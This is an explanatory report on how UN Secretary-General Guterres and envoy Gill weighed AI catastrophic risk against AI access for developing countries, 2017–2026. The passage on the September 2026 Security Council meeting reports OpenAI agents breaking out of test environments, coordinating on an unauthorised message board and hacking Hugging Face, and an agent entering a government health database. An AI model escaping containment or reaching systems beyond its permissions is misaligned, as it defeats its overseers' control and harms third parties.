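# António Guterres and Amandeep Gill on AI risk and development

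## The two officials and what they have the power to do

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, is the ninth Secretary-General of the United Nations. He took office on 1 January 2017, and his second and last term ends on 31 December 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, has been his envoy on technology since 2022. Both belong to the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, which makes proposals and administers what the member states decide.

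Guterres has warned that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, most strongly in 2026, and in June 2023 he spoke in favour of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His Secretariat's written programme and most of Gill's public statements deal more with getting AI to countries that lack it. Whether this apparent shift from risk to development was real depends a good deal on the dates and on what each man had the power to do.

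### Careers and succession

Guterres spoke about AI five months into the job, in *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), where he mentioned his background in engineering. But AI was never the main focus of his tenure. *What Is the Role of the UN Secretary-General?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists his main priorities as sustainable development, peace and human rights, inequality and UN reform. Those priorities made him likely to see AI partly as a development question.

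Gill has worked on both security and development. He joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked on disarmament and strategic technologies, according to Zee News' *Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill appointed as UN chief's Envoy on Technology*. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states negotiate arms control treaties. He then ran the staff of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres had set up in July 2018, and later headed I-DAIR, a Geneva research project on digital health and AI. Guterres made him Envoy on Technology in 2022. On 1 January 2025 the title became Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and Gill now leads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). According to his official biography in the United Nations' *Who we are*, he holds the rank of Under-Secretary-General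 and is tasked with guiding the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation and AI that member states adopted in 2024.

As of early December 2026, Guterres has no successor. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and the General Assembly appoints them. A recommendation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom). Before voting, the Council holds secret straw polls in which members "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate. The tenth, on 30 November, again produced no winner, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, got 11 encouragements and four discouragements. That would be enough votes, but two of the discouragements came from permanent members, who could veto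 her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates got eight encouragements and five discouragements, one of them from a permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana had the same totals, but with two permanent members against her. Rafael Grossi of Argentina got seven encouragements and eight discouragements, three of them from permanent members.

The UN Charter has no rule for a deadlock, as Massoud pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* (2026), and the UN has not announced who would be in charge on 1 January. Some diplomats speculate that an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker.

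The choice of the next Secretary-General could matter for AI. Grossi runs the nuclear agency that Guterres held up as a model, though he seems to have little to say about governing AI, which he calls "in and by itself neutral". Grynspan worries more about countries being left behind. Both descriptions come from Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, whose author sells AI tools to diplomats and cares mainly about whether the candidates would use AI inside the UN. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that continuing Guterres's unfinished AI initiatives will be a key task for his successor.

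### What a Secretary-General can do

On paper, the two officials have little power. *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter, which covers the Secretariat, makes the Secretary-General the "chief administrative officer" of the organisation and requires him to perform whatever other functions its main bodies assign him. Article 99 gives him the political power to bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. Article 100 forbids him and his staff to take instructions from any government. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2017), in *Introduction*, called the formal responsibilities of the job "few and ambiguous". The moderator of a 2026 debate between the candidates said the Secretary-General "commands no armies and writes no laws", according to the United Nations transcript.

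The two officials can only speak, convene experts and publish proposals, but these powers can achieve more than they seem to. In October 2023 Guterres convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts. According to Hickok and colleagues, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the group's final report, helped create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. Guterres could start that process and argue for its results, but he could not adopt them; governments did.

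Guterres's speech at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 July 2026, shows the limits of his power. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system a child can reach. He reported that more than 20 member states had answered his invitation to nominate centres for a network on AI skills, and he promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. These are requests and recommendations, so a company that ignores the pledge breaks no UN rule, and the fund will remain a proposal until governments back it and someone pays into it.

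Guterres also cannot found an agency. In June 2023 remarks favouring one for AI, he acknowledged that "only member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations", as quoted in Creamer Media's *UN chief Guterres backs proposal to form watchdog to monitor AI* (2023). He proposes the UN's regular budget but does not control the money, and CFR expects deep American funding cuts to limit what the UN can carry out.

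Gill's authority is even narrower. He advises the UN's leaders, coordinates the work of its many bodies and talks to governments and companies. His office works on the Global Dialogue alongside two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which jointly coordinate its secretariat.

Guterres's speeches are evidence of what the UN's leadership wants, and the Compact is evidence of what governments would agree to, so "the UN's position" on AI can mean either. If the Compact emphasizes development more than the speeches do, that may reflect bargaining among member states rather than a change of mind by Guterres.

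### The agency he had in mind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, both promotes and inspects nuclear technology. Governments created it by treaty. Its Statute is dated 23 October 1956 (IAEA, 1956) and came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II directs the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. The agency supports research, supplies or brokers materials and equipment, and trains scientists, with special regard for the Statute's "under-developed areas of the world". It also runs "safeguards", which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. Inspections depend on consent, because the Statute allows safeguards only on the agency's own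 assistance or at the request of the states concerned. The agency also sets safety standards. A person who asks for "an IAEA for AI" might therefore want inspectors, a body that brings the technology to poorer countries, or both.

### Risk first or access first?

UN speakers seldom stop to define their terms. In the July 2026 speech Guterres used "frontier systems" and "AI divide" without explaining either. The working definitions are these:

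- Catastrophic risk: the risk of death or damage on a very large scale.
- Existential risk: the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. UN speakers often use "existential" more loosely, for any very grave threat.
- Frontier AI: the most capable AI models at a given time.
- Capacity-building: helping countries acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use AI and to govern it.
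- AI divide: the gap between countries that have AI capacity and a say in its rules, and countries that have neither.

The UN has limited money and can get only limited attention from governments. Should it give priority to preventing disasters from frontier AI or to expanding access to AI in countries that have been left behind?

The main reason to put disasters first is that some would be permanent. A country that gets AI ten years late loses a great deal but can still catch up, whereas nobody could recover from a large enough catastrophe. Guterres made a version of this point in Geneva when he said that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed". Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that the Scientific Panel had by then warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether people misuse the technology or it causes the harm on its own.

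People who would put access first reply that exclusion is happening now and gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. Global Issues' *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024) reports that Guterres told a workshop in Shanghai that a handful of companies and even fewer countries hold most of the world's AI capacity. In a July 2026 speech, he said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. (The UN's own news report of the speech mistakenly gave the private figure as $500 trillion, several times the output of the world economy.) As examples of AI's benefits, he cited cancer scans read in minutes at a rural clinic and crop forecasts for smallholders as good as those of the biggest farming companies.

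In 2026, Guterres's position was roughly that AI safety and development each depend on the other. He named safety as the first of four priorities and capacity as the third, and he warned that the AI divide could become "a security gap" as well as a development gap. The reasoning is presumably that a government without engineers or computing power cannot test a model or enforce a rule about one, so safety standards would be enforced only in countries with the necessary experts. A government that gets nothing from AI also has little reason to accept restrictions on it. The IAEA's double mandate is a precedent for offering help and asking for checks in return.

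This seems right, but whoever sets the budget still has to favour one aim over the other. Training officials to evaluate AI systems serves both, though most of what a development programme would buy does not. A maths tutor for a village school is worth having, but it does nothing to stop a catastrophe that starts with a model built in California.

### The 2017 address

Guterres mentioned AI in his first address to the General Assembly's annual debate, on 19 September 2017. He organised the speech around seven "threats and tests", starting with nuclear weapons, terrorism, unresolved conflicts, climate change and inequality. He discussed AI in two sentences under the sixth, "the dark side of innovation", between the dark web and genetic engineering. The English text, *We are a World in Pieces* (Guterres, 2017), calls AI "a game changer" that could boost development and transform lives, but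 says it might also have a dramatic impact on labour markets and "on global security and the very fabric of societies".

Guterres delivered that passage in French, and the wording differs slightly from the English. In *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, Guterres (2017) spoke of an effect on "la société mondiale", or global society, where the English has global security. He quoted the English version to the Global Dialogue in 2026, and the UN's timeline of its AI work uses it too. The discrepancy is small, but it weakens any claim that he gave a clear security warning about AI as early as 2017.

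The rest of the passage covered cyber tools, AI and genetic engineering together. Guterres said these breakthroughs could cause "incalculable damage" unless people handled them responsibly, and that governments and international organisations were not prepared. He offered the UN as a forum for discussion. He did not mention extinction, a new agency or an AI divide, although when discussing inequality he complained of wide gaps in access to the benefits of research and innovation. By his later count, only two other leaders mentioned AI that year.

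### Main documents and speeches, 2017 to 2026

Policy Brief 5, the Secretariat's paper proposing a Global Digital Compact, came out before Guterres backed an AI agency, not after.

- 7 June 2017: Guterres commits himself to promoting global cooperation on AI in a video message to an AI summit.
- 19 September 2017: He gives AI two sentences in his General Assembly address.
- 25 September 2018: He tells the Assembly of AI's uses in translation and medicine, in extracts from Digital Watch (2021).
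- 2021: He publishes *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the future of international cooperation.
- May 2023: The Secretariat issues Policy Brief 5, which bears the date April 2023.
- 12 June 2023: Guterres says he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.
- 18 July 2023: He addresses the Security Council's first meeting on AI, which the United Kingdom convened, as UN News' *Guterres calls for AI ‘that bridges divides’, rather than pushing us apart* (2023) records.
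- 19 September 2023: He raises the IAEA model again before the General Assembly, according to The Washington Times (2023).
- October 2023: He launches the Advisory Body on AI.
- Early September 2024: He speaks to the Shanghai workshop on AI capacity-building.
- September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*, and member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- 25 September 2025: He launches the Global Dialogue in New York and names policy, science and capacity as the pillars of a global AI system, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*.
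- 6 July 2026: He opens the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the Scientific Panel presents its first report.

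## Guterres's warnings and the idea of an AI agency, 2023 to 2026

### The remark of 12 June 2023

Guterres first backed an AI agency in reply to a reporter at a press conference on 12 June 2023. He had called it to present a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech, and most of his opening statement concerned social media. He began, though, with generative AI, which produces text and images on request. He said its developers had called AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world had to take them seriously. But he did not want their warnings to distract from the harm that online platforms were already doing.

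Edith Lederer of the Associated Press then asked whether the UN should get world leaders talking about AI that September. Guterres replied that he would not compete with a summit that one member state was planning, and that he intended to create an advisory body. He also said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to the transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. In answer to a follow-up question, he said only member states could create such an agency. He liked that the IAEA was "knowledge-based" and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited".

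A Reuters report, carried by The New Arab as *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, presented this as support for a proposal by AI executives. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also supported the idea. Guterres did not specifically endorse any of the three powers OpenAI suggested. He said that OpenAI's chief executive had recently met the UN's senior managers, and that when developers asked for regulation it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

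"Backed" therefore slightly overstates what he said. In the same press conference, he said the technology changes so fast that norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow", which is a reason to doubt that an inspectorate would suit AI. For most purposes he preferred soft law, meaning codes of conduct and other non-binding norms that governments, companies and scientists keep revising together. The exception was weapons that kill without human control, which he wanted international law to prohibit. He did not explain how an agency with regulatory functions would fit with non-binding norms.

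### The proposal to the Security Council

Five weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Guterres included the idea in a prepared speech to the Security Council's first meeting on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and aid operations. He also listed disinformation, deepfakes, accidents and malfunctioning systems, and called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming".

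He was more careful about existential risk. In 2023 he told the Council that AI's "creators themselves" had warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". A few minutes later, speaking for himself, he argued that the UN Charter gave the organisation a mandate to reduce long-term global risks and that AI posed "just such a risk", but he did not call that risk existential.

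Guterres then welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity, and he named three models for it. They differ a great deal:

- The IAEA inspects, and it also helps countries use nuclear technology.
- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for air travel, which national authorities then apply to airlines and airports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science of climate change and makes no rules at all.

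A body like the IPCC would have been fairly easy to set up, and the UN has since created a similar one, the Scientific Panel. A body like the IAEA would need governments to let inspectors in. By naming all three models, Guterres avoided saying how much power he wanted the new entity to have.

He gave the agency equally broad tasks. It would help countries get the most out of AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer" whatever monitoring and governance its members agreed on. It would also collect expertise for governments that lacked it, and it could support joint research on AI tools for sustainable development. Development was therefore part of the agency idea from the beginning, and the later programme on access was consistent with the 2023 proposal.

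### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Guterres told the Council why AI would be hard to govern. He said that powerful models were already available to the public and that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world "leaving very little trace". Private companies also led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He recommended the IAEA model a few minutes later without saying what these difficulties meant for it, though each is relevant to it.

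The IAEA's safeguards work because bomb material is scarce and physical. Inspectors can weigh it, seal it and compare the amount present with the amount a state has declared. A trained AI model is a file, and once a company has published it, anyone can copy it and no inspector can get it back. The analogy with the IAEA therefore seems to break down almost completely for models already in circulation. It holds up better for the next frontier model, because training it takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are physical, and large data centres are difficult to hide. OpenAI's suggestion of tracking computing power was an attempt to find AI's equivalent of uranium. It would work only until somebody could train a dangerous model in a small building.

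Private ownership looks like less of an obstacle. In Japan, for instance, private companies run nuclear reactors under IAEA safeguards because the state has accepted inspections and requires the companies to cooperate. Governments could do the same with AI developers.

Guterres did not mention two further problems. The first is measurement. The IAEA considers about eight kilograms of plutonium enough that nobody can rule out a bomb. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, and safety tests can miss some of a model's abilities. The second is which countries would face inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, states without such weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them only where they choose to. The most capable AI systems belong to companies in the United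 States and China, so an AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers, which the IAEA mostly does not do.

The comparison is better for the other half of the IAEA's work, helping poorer countries. But the UN has no frontier AI of its own to share, so it would have to get it from the same companies and governments it hoped to inspect.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

In October 2023 Guterres gave the question of institutions to his High-Level Advisory Body on AI. His remarks at the launch, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*, differed in tone from the July speech and did not mention an AI agency. He set aside "a host of doomsday scenarios" and spoke about AI's promise for developing economies, the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries, and harms such as bias, surveillance and fraud. He asked for preliminary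 recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

The occasion, rather than a change of mind after three months, probably explains much of the difference. The Security Council deals with threats to peace, whereas the experts' advice was going into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact among all the member states, most of which are developing countries.

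The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 listed seven tasks for international governance, from the easiest, regular scientific assessment, to the hardest, enforcing norms. It did not choose a body to carry them out. In the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, the experts decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. They proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund, and a small AI office inside the Secretariat.

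The experts left open the possibility of creating an agency later. They wrote that member states might need to consider a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. This condition is sensible but vague, because the experts set no threshold for "more serious" and gave nobody the job of deciding when the risks had reached it.

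### Warnings without an agency in 2025

Guterres kept warning about AI after his own experts had not recommended creating an agency for it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that the climate crisis and an unlimited expansion of AI could both be existential threats to humanity, and that AI should serve people, not the other way round.

The United States, under President Biden, convened the Security Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea organised another for 24 September 2025. At the September meeting, Guterres told members that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". He asked for human control over every use of force, a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and help with skills, data and access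 so that all countries could shape AI. The UN's summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, contains no request from him for an agency.

By then the United States would have flatly opposed an agency. The American representative rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. Nine months earlier, the United States had itself convened the Council to discuss AI.

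### Stronger warnings in 2026

Opening the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods "to evaluate and verify risks". His red lines concerned human rights. Machines could inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but a human had to make each decision and answer for it. Under transparency, he wanted AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land use and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030, but he asked for nothing about dangerous capabilities.

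He mentioned the Advisory Body in one sentence, crediting it with calling for the world to govern AI together. He again did not mention an agency. He also told the delegates that theirs might be "the last generation able to set the terms" on which humans and machines coexist.

By September, AI developers were arguing about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea. President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax", according to *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne.

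Guterres responded at a press conference on 16 September, saying the world faced "three existential threats": "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He had attributed the existential warning about AI to its creators in 2023, but this time he made it himself. Because the list includes inequality, which is unlikely to cause human extinction, the phrase is better read as a statement of his priorities than as an estimate of extinction risk.

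Guterres was more precise about pauses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as warning that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem. Arms control negotiators face the same difficulty. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. If several agree to stop and nobody can check, each has reason to suspect the others and carry on in secret. Guterres said that slowing down "when risks become too great" would take "more than good intentions". It would presumably take some kind of inspection. This is the strongest case he made in any of these speeches for something like the IAEA, although he did not draw that conclusion himself.

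That day he made the more modest proposal that the countries with the most advanced AI should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. He thought a serious international summit made sense "at the right moment", but there was no time to prepare one for the following week, when world leaders would be in New York.

He developed this in his address to the General Assembly on 22 September. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, reports that Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rival powers set up ways to reduce misunderstandings and prevent escalation. His nuclear analogy in 2023 had been to the IAEA, a permanent organisation with a staff and inspectors, whereas he was now referring to channels between rivals who did not trust each other. Guterres also called for "responsible pacing" of AI development and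 for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight.

In the same debate, Trump rejected outright what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report published by Global Times. He said his government would watch the technology closely, but "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in".

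### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The next day France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the issue fell within the Council's responsibilities because AI was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to get.

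Recent events had given the subject some urgency. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had broken out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

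Four experts and executives briefed the Council, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what they asked for. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for systems that would let states verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that the agents had attacked, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against fear-based narratives and argued for open-source AI, which outsiders can download and modify, as a way to spread power.

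Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new structure. He said in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it through global governance. The United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits. He was willing to talk, but said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A serious argument for this position is that an international body could be slow, could entrench today's rules in a field that changes every few months, and could give rivals a say over American technology. Guterres himself had conceded the point about speed in June 2023.

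China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took a position closer to the UN's, though it differed from Guterres's. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He also attacked "digital hegemony", promoted open-source models and said every country should be free to choose its AI technology. A Chinese-language report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), adds that he asked for equal weight for development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework.

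That falls short of a commitment to admit inspectors. Open-source release also worsens the first two difficulties Guterres described in 2023, because it makes powerful models available to the public and means they can be moved anywhere. Russia was even less receptive, and its representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with international dialogue based on consensus between governments.

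On 16 September, a week before Kratsios made the case for leaving AI to national governments, Guterres accepted that protecting citizens from AI threats was the first responsibility of their own government. But he said global coordination was also indispensable, because AI "does not stop at borders, and neither do its risks". The attack on Hugging Face and the breach in Australia support him, at least on the narrow point that one country's AI can do damage in another, but they do not prove that a UN body would have prevented either incident. The United States and China may also prefer to deal with each other directly. The New York University analysis mentions a narrow agreement between them on AI incidents, which is close to the contact between leading countries that Guterres had asked for, but outside a universal UN system.

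### The request of November 2026

Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

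On the 24th he took the request to the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated his Geneva call for common baselines and verification methods and also called for "the safeguards those risks demand". A risk framework "backed by credible and independent oversight" would follow. He also wanted the companies held to account and said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility. He said that putting AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe".

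In 2026 Guterres asked for rules first and left the institution for later, the reverse of his 2023 proposal. The entity he proposed in 2023 would have both spread the benefits of AI and managed its risks. By 2026 he had separated these tasks, with a proposed fund and a network to build capacity and a framework to manage risk. He also asked explicitly for ways to verify risks in frontier systems, where in 2023 he had spoken only of "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He does not appear to have asked for an agency by name in any of his main appearances on AI in 2026.

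Whether the later request is weaker depends on what "independent oversight" means in practice. A committee that reads reports from governments would be much weaker than the IAEA. Inspectors with access to companies' models and data centres would amount to an agency, whatever the UN called them. Guterres has not said which he wants, perhaps because openly demanding inspectors would end discussions with Washington.

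The one-year deadline runs to November 2027, almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office. His previous deadline for a binding agreement on AI did not work. In July 2023 he wanted governments to conclude negotiations by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that kill without human control, but in November 2026 he was still asking them to start negotiating.

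## Development and inclusion in the Secretariat's written programme

Guterres issued the Secretariat's main papers on AI under his own name and in the first person ("I propose"), although officials presumably drafted them. Any contrast between his speeches and the written programme is therefore between two sets of his own statements. The programme began almost two years before he spoke in favour of an AI agency in June 2023.

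### Our Common Agenda, 2021

Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* in September 2021, at the request of member states. The report ranged from vaccines to taxation, and AI was a small part of it. He proposed a Global Digital Compact that would connect everyone to the internet, protect people's data, apply human rights online and promote the regulation of AI in line with shared values. He also listed autonomous weapons among the strategic risks that governments should reduce.

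A year before ChatGPT came out, and with Covid-19 in mind, he asked for an effort to define the extreme, catastrophic and existential risks facing humanity. He also proposed a regular UN report on global risks and an Emergency Platform, a standing plan for bringing governments together in a large crisis. His proposals for AI, however, were about regulation and rights.

### How Policy Brief 5 begins

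In May 2023 Guterres developed the compact idea in Policy Brief 5, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023).

He began with internet access. The number of people online had grown from 1 billion in 2002 to 5.3 billion, but very unevenly. About 89 per cent of people in Europe were online, against 21 per cent of women in low-income countries. A smartphone cost more than 40 per cent of an average month's income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and Africans paid over three times the global average for mobile data.

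He also said that many developing countries risked supplying raw data to foreign companies and then paying for the services built on it. He called the gap in innovation "even more stark". The United States and China had half of the world's largest data centres and 70 per cent of its AI talent.

Guterres did not mention what he called a "massive governance gap" behind these divides until the fifth paragraph. He complained that it was easier to bring an AI chatbot to market than a soft toy. He said this was because private companies develop the technology while governments, after decades of underinvestment, lack the people to assess it. If he is right, fixing weak regulation largely means building up the state, which is also what a development programme does. This is probably why the brief is hard to classify as being about either risk or development.

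Guterres then named three areas for cooperation. The first was closing the digital divide and speeding up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals by connecting the remaining 2.7 billion people, teaching digital skills and building public digital services. The second was making the online space open and safe through privacy rules, safety standards and accountability for platforms. The third was AI. He wanted pledges for connectivity to reach $100 billion by 2030, but he set no funding figure for any of his AI proposals.

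### What Guterres wrote about AI

Seven of the brief's 70 numbered paragraphs deal mainly with AI, and most concern its dangers. Guterres wrote that companies were racing to release systems before anyone could explain their outputs or rely on them. He worried about misinformation, sudden changes in education and work, and governments using AI in courts, surveillance and war without legal safeguards. He thought weapons that operate without human control could lead into "uncharted waters" for international security.

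He followed this with his strongest sentence: "The potential for escalation and for global harms that we cannot mitigate is alarming." It comes directly after the remark on weapons, so he may have been thinking mainly of war. But a global harm that nobody can mitigate is close to what others mean by a catastrophe, and the wording could also cover one that did not start with a weapon.

The brief mentions existential risk in a single sentence, among its recommended actions. A separate panel, the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, had proposed a fund for research and preparedness on "the existential risks that could arise from ungoverned AI evolution", and Guterres asked member states to consider it. The brief does not mention human extinction or propose an agency.

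His own proposals included a good deal of what people now call AI safety:

- Governments and industry should "urgently launch" a joint research effort to make AI systems safe, interpretable and aligned with human values.
- Governments should consider requiring that a minimum share of AI investment go to governance and alignment.
- A high-level advisory body should meet regularly and could suggest options for international standards. He convened a version of it that October.
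- Developers should document and report cases of harm, and governments should consider banning uses that human rights law cannot justify.

He also noted that the many existing sets of ethical principles tended to agree that AI should be "capable of being shut down". He wanted governments, companies and others to make sure that new technologies fitted human values before they were widely used.

The written programme already included the ideas about severe risk when Guterres spoke to reporters on 12 June, but the public debate had changed since it was written. On 30 May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres's remark about an existential threat on a par with nuclear war closely followed the statement's wording.

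### Criticism from IT for Change

Anita Gurumurthy and four colleagues at IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on technology and social justice, responded to the brief in Bot Populi about a week after it came out. They approved of its diagnosis, including the passages on inequality, but called the brief's "development blind spot" its Achilles heel.

They objected mainly to corporate power. Guterres had written that industry self-regulation was not enough, yet for online platforms he relied on codes of conduct and on UN business principles that nobody can enforce. They thought AI needed international rules, because large companies operate across borders and an advisory body can only offer guidance. They also distrusted his plans to pool data and money with companies. Developing countries might contribute their data to a common store and then have to buy products that foreign firms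 had built from it. They wanted fairer terms for digital trade, reform of intellectual property, and finance for countries to build their own infrastructure.

They also had doubts about the proposed Digital Cooperation Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society. They expected it to repeat the faults of the existing Internet Governance Forum, where participants discuss issues but don't make decisions.

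Much of this is fair, but some of it asks Guterres for things he could not deliver. The brief was a contribution to negotiations among governments, and if he had demanded binding rules for American and Chinese companies, he would probably have lost the support of two governments he needed. Trade rules and intellectual property are mainly the responsibility of the World Trade Organization and the World Intellectual Property Organization. He did ask for some hard measures, such as legal protection for personal data and a fixed share of development aid for digital projects. Still, he could have named trade and intellectual property as part of the problem, since a policy brief is not binding.

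Gurumurthy and colleagues mentioned existential risk only in passing, when summarising the brief's aims. They feared instead that AI would work well but a few companies would own it.

### What governments changed in the Compact

UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024, after negotiations led by Sweden and Zambia. The member states called it "development-oriented and rooted in the 2030 Agenda", the plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals. They promised targeted efforts for the poorest countries, landlocked countries and small island states, and limited the agreement to "the non-military domain".

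The fifth and last of its objectives concerns AI. Set against the brief, the changes are considerable:

| Subject | Policy Brief 5 (2023) | Compact, mainly its AI section (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A possible fund for research and preparedness | Not mentioned |
| Safety research | A joint programme of governments and industry, with a possible minimum share of investment | A general promise to promote scientific understanding |
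| Expert advice | An advisory body including states, companies and civil society | A scientific panel with balanced geographic representation |
| Discussion among states | An annual forum on all digital issues | A Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| AI in weapons | A warning | Outside the agreement's scope |
| Bans on some uses | For states to consider | None |
| Help for developing countries | Mostly training for regulators and pooled AI expertise | Computing power, open models, data sets, training and a request for funding options |

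Governments kept the language on transparency, accountability and human oversight, as well as the idea of an expert body, which they made more scientific. They dropped nearly everything specific about severe harm, leaving a call for a "risk-based approach" and a line in the introduction about "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". Most of what they added concerns capacity, including help with high-performance computing and support for local languages.

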